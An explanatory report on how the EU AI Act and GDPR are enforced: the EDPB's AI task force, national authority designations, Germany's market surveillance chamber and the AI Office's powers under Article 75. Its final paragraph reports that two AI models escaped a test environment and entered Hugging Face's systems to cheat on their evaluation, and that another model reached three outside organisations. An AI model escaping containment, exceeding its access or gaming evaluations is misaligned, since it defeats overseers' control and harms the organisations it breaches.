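# The EDPB's AI Enforcement Task Force and the supervisory structure of the EU AI Act

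## What is the EDPB's AI task force, and who enforces the AI Act?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people whose personal data an organisation uses, whatever the technology. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats AI largely as a product. A company that puts an AI system on the market has to meet requirements that grow stricter with the risk of the system's use, roughly as a maker of lifts or medical devices does. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. Uses at the highest level are banned. The next level covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs or credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

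A CV-sorting tool falls under both the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR covers the use of applicants' data, including whether the employer had a legal ground for it and told the applicants, while the AI Act covers the tool itself, including whether its developer tested and documented it properly. Data protection authorities (DPAs), the independent national regulators, enforce the GDPR. National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office handle most AI Act enforcement. One agency can do both jobs, but being a DPA does not by itself give an agency AI Act powers, so DPAs jointly asked governments for some of them in July 2024.

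The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep GDPR enforcement consistent across countries. Its members are the national data protection authorities (DPAs) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The AI Enforcement Task Force is one of the EDPB's working groups and, despite its name, has no part in enforcing the AI Act.

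### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

The group began as a task force on a single product, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The EDPB set it up in April 2023, after Italy's DPA acted alone in March to curb the chatbot. On the day of the announcement, Spain's authority said it would open its own preliminary investigation, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force*. Germany's data protection commissioner had already said that Germany could follow Italy.

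When a company has its main EU establishment in one country, that country's DPA leads the cross-border cases against it. OpenAI had no EU establishment, so, as the law firm William Fry explains, this "one-stop shop" did not apply and several DPAs opened separate investigations. The task force was a way to keep those investigations consistent.

The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks that the board's members spelled out for the taskforce in January 2024. The DPAs were to exchange information about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, coordinate what they told the public, and quickly draw up a list of issues on which they needed a common approach. The tasks did not include deciding cases.

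By the time that report came out in May 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become OpenAI's lead authority, because OpenAI had established an Irish company on 15 February. William Fry notes that several older national investigations stayed open. The report gave the DPAs' preliminary views, including on whether OpenAI could lawfully collect training data by scraping the web. In its summary, which PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) reproduces, the EDPB adds that these views did not prejudge any DPA's own investigation. The report had no direct legal effect on OpenAI, but The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* presented it as criticism of several of the company's practices. The task force had also written a joint list of questions.

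When the task force was about a year old, EDPB members voted 18 to 12 against extending it to other generative AI tools, according to Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’*.

The EDPB's members changed course in February 2025, after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in Europe. On 30 January Italy's DPA had ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data. Nelson reported in *European watchdog warns China's Deepseek AI on 'further regulatory action'* that authorities in France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, among others, were questioning the company about its data collection. At their meeting on 11 February the EDPB's members agreed that the ChatGPT group should cover AI enforcement and serve as the forum for coordinating on DeepSeek. The minutes, the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting*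 (2025), also record a decision to create a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters, on the condition that it would not limit any DPA's power to act.

The next day, the EDPB (2025) announced a task force on "AI enforcement". According to the EDPB's *103rd Plenary meeting* (2025), members agreed on a narrower version in March, with the name "Generative AI enforcement Task Force" and a focus on companies with no establishment in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA). So the group still deals mainly with the situation of 2023, in which a popular chatbot arrives from abroad and no single DPA is in charge of it. An AI hiring tool from a company based in Munich would be well outside that focus.

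### What the task force can do, and what only authorities can do

In the task force, data protection authorities (DPAs) can tell each other what they are investigating, compare how they interpret the law and agree on what to say in public. If they reach a common position, each DPA still has to apply it in its own cases.

The DPAs themselves hold the legal powers. A DPA can demand documents, inspect premises, and order a company to change or stop its use of personal data, as Italy's did with DeepSeek. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* (2026), national authorities imposed about €1.15 billion in GDPR fines in 2025. Ireland and France accounted for about 89% of that sum, and a single Irish decision against TikTok made up almost half of it.

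Ireland's share reflects the lead authority system. Many large technology companies have their main EU establishment there, and for a company of that kind a cross-border case runs as follows:

1. The lead supervisory authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other DPAs concerned.
2. Those DPAs have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects a relevant and reasoned objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which settles it with a decision that binds the DPAs (Article 65 GDPR).
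4. The lead authority then issues the final decision to the company, in line with the EDPB's ruling.

A DPA can also use an urgent procedure under Article 66 when it thinks people need protection before the normal procedure can finish.

The EDPB therefore has some hard power, since it can overrule a national regulator. In 2025 there were 414 cross-border cases and 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, 572 of which led to final decisions, but McCann FitzGerald count no binding decision under either article, for the second year running. The EDPB reads this as a sign of growing consensus. That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if DPAs had become less willing to force a dispute. Binding decisions also bring litigation. The EDPB (2026) minutes for March show that the board was still defending a 2023 decision in the EU's General Court early in 2026.

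None of this gives the task force any power under the AI Act. Only the full Board can adopt binding decisions, which are addressed to DPAs and can deal only with the GDPR. Lead authority status is also limited to the GDPR. The Irish DPA leads GDPR cases against a company because of where that company is established, but this does not make it the company's supervisor under the AI Act.

The system also leaves much of the largest AI business outside the task force's focus. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) described talks with several global technology companies for which it is the lead authority, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Some had planned to train AI models on private messages that their AI agents could reach once a user connected an email or messaging account. The DPC told them this would break the GDPR and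 secured commitments that it will not happen. It acted as lead authority, and although it mentioned cooperation with other European DPAs in general terms, it did not credit the task force.

### What has come of it since 2025

Little about the task force's work is public. In March 2025 the coordinator said that the task force would prepare a report on its work in future, as it had on ChatGPT, but none seems to have appeared. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the EDPB's annual report for 2025 describes the group as a platform for exchanging information on generative AI investigations and coordinating public communication. That description covers its mandate and mentions no case or common position.

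One of the few later references to the task force is in minutes that the EDPB (2026) approved in January, which record that the Chair reminded members in December 2025 that it still needed a coordinator. The vacancy may reflect a lack of staff across the Board more than indifference to AI, since the EDPB's general enforcement subgroup also lacked a second coordinator for most of 2025 and again in June 2026.

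The quick response team has left even less of a record. In March 2025, members agreed that it would have up to two people from each DPA, who would keep in touch through a messaging application and perhaps email. They planned a six-month pilot followed by a discussion, which pointed to September. The EDPB's *108th Plenary meeting* (2025), the minutes for that month, has no visible item on the team or the task force. Neither do the EDPB (2025) minutes for October, the minutes for January, February and March 2026, or the EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026), from June. The two groups may still have been active, since several of these documents have redactions and DPAs are unlikely to discuss live investigations in public. But outsiders cannot tell whether either group changed the result of any case.

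AI matters also reach the EDPB by other routes. At the June 2026 meeting, Spain's DPA presented findings on third-party trackers in generative AI services and said it expected complaints. In February, the EDPB's Chair signed a statement by 61 authorities worldwide about AI-generated images of identifiable people. A working group of the Global Privacy Assembly coordinated the statement, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. Individual DPAs still issue national orders themselves, such as Italy's against DeepSeek.

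### Who enforces the AI Act

Separate bodies enforce the AI Act. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, and three bodies work at EU level. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved more of the supervision to the AI Office.

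| Body | What it supervises | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | AI systems on the national market, except those that fall to the AI Office or the EDPS | Demand documents, test systems, order corrections or withdrawal, fine companies |
| National notifying authorities | The independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems ("notified bodies") | Approve and monitor these bodies, suspend or withdraw their status |
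| AI Office (part of the European Commission) | General-purpose AI models, and certain AI systems such as those that a model's developer builds on its own model | Demand information and access, evaluate models, inspect; the Commission can fine |
| AI Board (member state representatives) | No companies or systems | Advise and coordinate; it cannot give orders to companies |
| EDPS | AI systems of the EU's own institutions | Act as their market surveillance authority, including by fining them |

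A "general-purpose AI model" can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. The models behind ChatGPT are the familiar example. The AI Office's powers over such models are recent, and its technical staff is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could demand access to the most advanced models from 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people.

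The EDPS is the only body with a fixed place in both the EDPB and the AI Act's supervisory structure. It is a member of the EDPB, and it supervises the EU's institutions under the AI Act and under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data protection law that applies to them in place of the GDPR. The EDPS now presents itself as the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority". According to the summary of its annual report, in 2025 it created an AI unit and began a pilot "sandbox", a supervised setting in which EU institutions can test AI systems. It has no authority over organisations outside the EU institutions, such as banks or other employers.

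Penalties under the AI Act can exceed those under the GDPR. For a banned practice, most companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the AI Act's rules apply

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the largest group of them. These are the main dates as they now stand:

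| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; the end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
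| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities |

The December 2027 date, originally 2 August 2026, matters most for the overlap with data protection, because the Annex III uses largely involve systems that judge people based on their data. According to Orrick, a system on the market before the new date comes under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, except for systems for public authorities, which have until 2030.

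The GDPR already applies, so if an employer's CV-sorting tool misuses applicants' data, a DPA can investigate and fine the employer now. A market surveillance authority could also step in now if the tool involved a banned practice, such as inferring workers' emotions, but it cannot yet hold the developer to the AI Act's high-risk requirements for testing and documentation. If the tool is already on sale and nobody substantially changes it, those requirements may never apply to it.

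## Which AI systems did the EDPB want data protection authorities to supervise, and did governments agree?

On 16 July 2024, four days after the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal, the EDPB adopted Statement 3/2024, which recommended that governments name data protection authorities (DPAs) as the market surveillance authorities for many of the AI systems that identify or judge people. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities.

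Most governments have not gone that far. Only Luxembourg has proposed its DPA as the main supervisor, and communications regulators have been a much more common choice. The Act limits who can supervise AI systems used in policing, border control and the courts, and the debate there has been about which bodies are independent enough.

### What the AI Act already required

For most AI systems, a government can give the job to any authority that works independently, impartially and without bias. Article 74(8) sets a stricter test for a group of systems that public authorities mostly use on the public. The current wording, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), works as follows:

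1. The system has to be high-risk and appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.
2. It has to serve one of certain purposes. All the listed systems for law enforcement, for migration, asylum and border control, and for justice and democratic processes qualify (points 6, 7 and 8 of the annex). Biometric systems (point 1), such as face recognition and emotion recognition, qualify only in so far as someone uses them for law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy.
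3. For these systems the government must choose either a DPA or another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680.

So a police face recognition system falls under Article 74(8), while a shop's system for reading customers' emotions does not.

The directive in step 3 is the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice, where it applies in place of the GDPR. It requires the authority to be completely independent, take no instructions from anyone, and have its own staff and budget. The authority's members must also have suitable qualifications, particularly in data protection. In practice these conditions describe a DPA, but a government can give the job to a different body if it meets the same conditions.

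### What the EDPB added

The EDPB recommended that DPAs supervise all the Article 74(8) systems. The law firm Wiggin's *EU AI Act* includes the words "as already indicated in the AI Act" in its summary of this recommendation. That wording overstates the Act's position, because the Act lets governments choose between a DPA and an equally independent body. The EDPB was asking them to choose the DPA every time.

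The EDPB also asked governments to consider having DPAs supervise the other uses in Annex III, especially where a system is likely to affect people's rights over their personal data. This was a much broader request, because the rest of the annex includes hiring, education and access to essential services. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*, governments were to take account of their own DPA's views when they decided.

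A summary on the legal news site Mondaq mentions an exception for sectors where the Act prescribes a particular authority. For example, Article 74(6) assigns a bank's credit-scoring system to the financial supervisor, although a government can choose another authority in appropriate circumstances. The Act prescribes no supervisor for an employer's CV-sorting tool, so it is a good example of the systems the EDPB wanted data protection authorities to supervise.

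| What the EDPB asked for | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| DPAs supervise police, border, justice and election-related systems | A DPA or an equally independent authority |
| Governments consider DPAs for other Annex III systems that affect personal data rights | A free choice, except in sectors with a prescribed authority |
| DPAs that take on this work also become the national "single point of contact" | One market surveillance authority as contact point, of the government's choosing |
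| Clear procedures for cooperation between AI Act supervisors and other regulators | Governments must make coordination easier, but Article 74(10) sets no procedure |

The EDPB also asked for the Commission's AI Office to cooperate with DPAs, and for DPAs to have a proper role in supervising general-purpose AI models that involve personal data.

None of these requests bound governments.

### The case for DPAs, and the case against

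Germany had the most detailed public debate about this. Its government wanted the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, to be the main AI Act authority. Germany's data protection authorities had been seeking this role since before the EDPB's statement.

The EDPB's independence argument is strongest when the state uses the AI. A police force is part of the government, so a supervisor that takes orders from a minister would be checking another part of the same government. Sombetzki (2026) made a similar point in a written statement for a parliamentary hearing, recommending DPAs for high-risk systems that the state uses. The argument is weaker for a private hiring tool, because a regulator under a ministry has no obvious reason to favour the employer.

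It does apply to some government systems that Article 74(8) leaves out. For example, Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), contains an arrangement for federal tax authorities that a DPA could hardly accept. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaks the AI Act, it can use its enforcement powers only with the Finance Ministry's agreement. If the two have not agreed by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case.

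It is harder to judge whether DPAs have the right experience. The EDPB pointed out that they already assess how technology affects fundamental rights, and that most AI systems use personal data. The German government replied in the explanatory notes to its bill that DPAs focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) called this a problematic generalisation in the *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026). The commissioner noted that the AI Act uses the independence of DPAs as its benchmark for the most sensitive systems, and that protecting rights is part of regulating AI.

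That is a fair answer on rights, but it does not show that DPAs can assess products. Much of the Act's high-risk regime concerns testing, technical documentation and quality control, so a DPA that supervised CV-sorting tools would have to recruit people who can tell whether a developer validated its model properly. A telecoms regulator supervising the same tools would have to recruit people who can recognise discrimination in hiring.

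The EDPB also argued that a DPA with both jobs would give companies a single contact. This works well for the CV-sorting tool, because one authority could examine both the applicants' data and the tool, but less well in a federal country such as Germany, which has 17 state DPAs, two of them in Bavaria, as well as a federal one. In July 2024 heise online reported that some experts preferred the Federal Network Agency because they believed only a central authority could ensure "uniform supervisory density". Verena Pausder, head of Germany's Startup Association, later objected to a "federal confusion of competencies", according to heise online's *AI regulation*. A 2026 resolution of the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, also called for uniform market surveillance and further work towards a "one-stop shop".

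This argument favors a single regulator, so it counts against DPAs only in countries that have many of them. Luxembourg has one national DPA, which could serve as its single regulator.

DPAs may already be short of staff, and the new work is costly. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which checks the cost of German bills, estimated that the February 2026 draft would cost about €15.9 million a year at the federal level and €33.1 million for the states. That draft mostly leaves DPAs out, though. Any authority that does the work needs new funds, so limited resources seem a weak reason to prefer one over another.

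German DPAs did not all ask for the same thing either. In September 2025 the state authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) protested against the government's plans in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). They wanted to supervise the Article 74(8) systems, but said DPAs did not need to handle all market surveillance. The federal commissioner did not join the protest, and the commissioner's statement to parliament six months later focused on clearer rules for cooperation.

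### What governments decided

*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. In September, Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland, which had named about 15 authorities, was one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act.

In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament research note. The list, published in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still had eight entries in April, and three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were marked as awaiting a final national decision. It omitted Denmark, although the Danish law had been in force since the day of the deadline for naming authorities. The Commission can open infringement proceedings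 against countries that missed the deadline.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks national designations, published a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Ten months after the deadline, 18 countries had therefore still not named both, and several of the nine that had, including Italy and Finland, had done so late. Germany's law has since raised the number with both authorities to at least ten.

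The choices differ a great deal:

| Country | Status | Main or coordinating authority | Role of the DPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Law in force since 29 July 2026 | Federal Network Agency | Neither the general role nor the Article 74(8) role at federal level |
| Italy | Law in force since October 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency | Neither |
| Ireland | Order made in 2025 | 15 authorities, with a minister as contact point | No general role |
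| France | Draft law | Consumer protection and competition directorate | No general role |
| Spain | Agency created in 2023, further law in draft | Spain's AI supervisory agency | No general role |
| Netherlands | Draft law, April 2026 | The DPA and the digital infrastructure inspectorate | General role, sharing the coordination of ten authorities |
| Luxembourg | Draft law, December 2024 | The DPA | General role, and contact point |

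In Ireland, France and Spain, several sectoral authorities share the work, so a DPA can still supervise the Article 74(8) systems without having the general role. The institute's overview does not specify which authority supervises which systems. Mondaq suggested in 2024 that the Irish Data Protection Commission could see its responsibilities "greatly expanded", because it is already the lead authority for many large technology companies under the GDPR. The Irish government instead divided the AI Act among existing regulators and planned a National AI Office to coordinate them.

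The oddest case is Italy, where the law gave market surveillance to the cybersecurity agency even though the DPA had handled the ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases and probably had as much AI experience as any in Europe.

Among smaller countries, Denmark and Malta made their DPAs market surveillance authorities alongside other bodies, and a Slovak draft would do something similar. But communications regulators lead or serve as the contact point in Cyprus, Lithuania, Slovenia, Finland and Germany, and the Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania and Sweden have proposed the same. Hungary named its Minister for Enterprise Development instead. A serving minister seems unlikely to pass the independence test in Article 74(8), so Hungary would probably need another body to supervise police and border systems.

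### Germany's independent chamber

Germany used the second option in Article 74(8). Its law creates an "AI market surveillance chamber" inside the Federal Network Agency for the systems that Article 74(8) covers. The law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Schäfer in *Bundesnetzagentur*. The chamber's three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who decide by simple majority. The chamber takes no instructions and reports to parliament every year. It uses the agency's staff and money, but employees answer only to the chamber while they work for it.

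Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, had argued in the state DPAs' protest that EU law already gave this task to DPAs and that Germany could not change it. This overstates Article 74(8), which plainly allows another authority. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of German DPAs, described the rule more carefully, accepting that the authority could be a DPA or a body subject to the same conditions, while stressing the article's link to data protection supervision.

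It is still unclear whether the chamber meets those conditions. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) reports two doubts. One is that the Act refers to another authority "designated" under the directive's conditions, which might mean a body that already existed, whereas Germany created a new one. This objection looks weak because the wording is looser in other language versions of the Act.

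The doubt about independence seems more serious. During the legislative process, critics questioned the chamber's budget and its members' qualifications, and the law does not require members to have any knowledge of data protection. Members also keep their other duties at the agency. The law guarantees complete independence to the chamber but has no comparable guarantee for the rest of the agency, so the same three people are free from instructions when they decide about a police system but may not be in their other work. Simmons & Simmons expects a challenge to the chamber's legal basis once it starts to take enforcement decisions.

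The state DPAs did get what they wanted on state authorities' use of AI for their own tasks, which they had argued a federal agency could not constitutionally supervise. Under the final law, each state's own law determines who supervises its public bodies, and a state can still choose its DPA.

### Who supervises police face recognition?

Suppose police use face recognition to search a database for a robbery suspect caught on video. The AI Act covers the system, including its accuracy, documentation and human oversight of its results, while data protection law covers the search, including whether the police had a legal basis for using people's biometric data. For police work, data protection law is mainly the national law implementing Directive 2016/680. The GDPR covers only the police's other uses of data, such as staff records.

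| Police force | Supervisor under the AI Act | Supervisor under data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Federal Police | The chamber in the Federal Network Agency | The federal data protection commissioner |
| Berlin's state police | Whichever authority Berlin's law designates | Berlin's data protection commissioner |
| Luxembourg's police | The national DPA, under the draft law | The national DPA |

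In Luxembourg, one authority could examine the system and the search in a single investigation, if parliament adopts the bill as drafted.

Germany splits the work, and the chamber's part is narrower than the table suggests. The chamber may not check whether the police met the legal conditions for ordering a particular search, or how they used the system in an individual case. It must involve the data protection commissioner where the commissioner's responsibilities are affected. If it finds that the Federal Police broke the AI Act, it must let the body that oversees the force comment before it takes any measures. It can skip this step in an emergency for most public bodies, but not for law enforcement. It can fine the company that supplied the system but not the police, because the German law rules out fines against public bodies.

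For now, the data protection supervisors do most of the supervision in both countries. The Act's bans already restrict live face recognition by police in public places, but the high-risk duties that would apply to the robbery search start in December 2027 at the earliest.

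## When does the Commission's AI Office supervise instead of national authorities?

The AI Office supervises an AI system in two situations. Either the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, or the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Office also supervises general-purpose models, regardless of who builds on them.

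The rules are in Article 75 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely rewrote that article.

### Models and systems

People normally use a general-purpose AI model through a system, which adds an interface, instructions and often a particular purpose. ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on its own models. A software company in Munich could pay OpenAI for access to a model and build a CV-sorting tool on it.

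The Act sets separate duties for models and systems. A model's developer must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The duties for a system depend mainly on what it is used for.

Which authority supervises a system depends on who made its two layers. In the table, as in the Act, a system's provider develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer uses it.

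| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an employer that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting tool from the Munich company, built on OpenAI's model | A national authority (the AI Office supervises only the model) | A national authority |
| CV-sorting tool from OpenAI, built on its own model | The AI Office | A national authority |
| CV-sorting tool with no general-purpose model in it | A national authority | A national authority |
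| CV-sorting tool inside a very large online platform | The AI Office | A national authority |

The last column changes only if the employer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Two employers with nearly identical tools may therefore have the same national supervisor even if their providers have different supervisors.

### What Article 75 covers and leaves out

The original Act let the AI Office supervise AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the Office sole authority over these systems and over AI systems in large platforms, except for systems related to regulated products. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended this to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same group, and added three more exceptions.

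The four exceptions, which leave a system with national authorities even if one company made both layers, are:

1. AI systems related to products that the EU safety laws in Annex I cover, such as medical devices.
2. AI systems in point 2 of Annex III, which deals with critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply.
3. AI systems "provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions", insofar as they fall under Article 74(6).
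4. AI systems in point 8 of Annex III as regards the administration of justice, such as tools that help judges research the law.

The third exception is badly drafted. Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so if the condition applied to all three groups, the words about police and border authorities would have no effect. The more sensible reading is that the condition applies only to financial institutions.

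Even on that reading, the exception covers little police AI. It applies only to systems that the police themselves provide, and it matters only if the same police force, or another body in the same undertaking, developed the general-purpose model, which few police forces are likely to do. If a model developer builds an investigation assistant on its own model and sells it to the police, the AI Office supervises the developer, and the country's independent authority under Article 74(8) supervises only the police force's use of the system.

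In Germany, the chamber in the Federal Network Agency could then fine neither the developer nor the Federal Police. The AI Office would supervise the developer, and German law does not let the chamber fine the police. The chamber could still order the police to correct how they use the system.

The authorities designated under Article 74(8) keep full responsibility for systems that do not meet the same-developer test, unless a large platform is involved. These probably include most police face recognition systems, which usually rely on specialised models. The authorities also keep responsibility for systems used by courts. Point 8 of Annex III covers both courts and elections, but the exception mentions only justice, so the AI Office supervises a tool for influencing voters if its provider also developed the model.

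None of the four exceptions applies to very large platforms and search engines. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It already supervises them under that law, which requires them to assess their risks and undergo audits. Those assessments are to be the starting point for examining a platform's AI, although the Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act separately.

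### When a national authority wants the Office to act

A market surveillance authority that suspects a breach of the AI Act involving a system the AI Office supervises cannot open its own case under the Act against the provider. It can send the Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, setting out the facts and the rules the provider may have broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either stating that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it will not.

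The Office must answer the national authority's request, but it doesn't have to open a case. If it declines, Article 75 gives the authority no power to take over. Four months is also a long wait if a chatbot is already harming people.

The Office shares information with national authorities too. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision report serious incidents to it, and the Office passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. It must also notify the national authority before it restricts or recalls a system on that country's market.

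### Powers and penalties

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendment spelled out how it can use them:

- It can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may decline, or by a binding decision. A company that answers must answer correctly in both cases.
- It can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and keep relevant documents.
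- Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.
- It can make a company's promises binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them.
- It can order corrections, restrict a system or recall it, and charge the company for the cost of supervision in cases of non-compliance.

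Before it finds a breach, the Office has to send the company its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

| Breach | Maximum fine for most companies |
|---|---|
| A banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Other breaches, including breaking a binding commitment | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
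| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |
| Continued refusal to comply with certain orders | A daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover |

Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the Office can use these powers mainly to enforce the Act's bans and its transparency rules, such as the requirement to mark AI-generated content.

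The Commission's powers over models come from other articles. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### What the EDPB and EDPS asked for

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, their January 2026 response to the Commission's proposal, the EDPB and the EDPS accepted that these systems would benefit from central supervision. Their objections were about its limits and the role of data protection authorities (DPAs) in it.

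| Request or concern | Adopted law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DPAs should take part in EU-level sandboxes | The AI Office must work closely with the relevant authorities, and later rules must cover DPAs' involvement and supervision | Largely accepted |
| The Act should settle which DPA is competent in such a sandbox | The Commission is to set the detailed rules later | Not accepted |
| The EDPB should advise on data protection in these sandboxes | No role for the EDPB | Not accepted |
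| The EDPB should be an observer at the AI Board | No change to the Board's composition | Not accepted |
| The law should specify which types of model trigger exclusive competence | More exceptions for systems, but no list of model types | Partly accepted |
| National authorities might be unable to act if the Office does not | A right to a reasoned reply within four months | Partly accepted |
| The Office should coordinate closely with DPAs on privacy risks | A duty to consult authorities involved in applying the Act, "where appropriate" | Partly accepted |
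| Article 75 itself should exclude EU institutions' systems | An exclusion only in a recital | Not accepted |

The AI Office may now set up a sandbox in which companies can test the kinds of AI systems it supervises before launch. If a DPA takes an active part and the company follows its guidance, DPAs cannot fine the company under the GDPR for what happens in the sandbox. The choice of DPA therefore matters, because a mistake by one could limit what others can do. The law left it to the Commission to settle which DPA takes part.

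The EDPB would have used a seat at the AI Board to follow discussions that touch on data protection. The EDPS already has observer status there. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wojciech Wiewiórowski (2026), who heads the EDPS, told members of the European Parliament that it had "consolidated" that role and that it is also a full member of the group of all market surveillance authorities. The EDPS can pass on concerns about data protection, but it does not represent the national DPAs.

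The request about EU institutions mattered most to the EDPS. In the press release on the opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), Wiewiórowski said that the AI Office's role must not affect independent supervision of the institutions' own AI. The EDPS surveyed the institutions and found that high-risk uses were most concentrated in security and justice, and in employment.

Recital 31 of the amending law leaves supervision of these systems to the EDPS. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a rule. The EDPS's authority is still fairly secure, because Article 74(9), which the legislators did not change, makes it the market surveillance authority for EU institutions. The case is harder when an EU agency uses a commercial chatbot whose maker also built the model. Article 74(9) puts the agency under the EDPS, while Article 75 puts the chatbot's maker under the AI Office, and the recital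 does not clearly settle who supervises the product.

The legislators seem to have been more willing to follow the EDPB's opinion on the Act's other rules than to give the EDPB a formal role. They kept a simplified version of a registration duty that the Commission wanted to delete. They also restored the rule that companies may use sensitive data to correct bias only when "strictly necessary".

### Enforcement since August 2026

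The Commission used its powers over general-purpose models within weeks of getting them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

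In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it.

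The security questions followed serious incidents that summer. Stan reported that in July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations.

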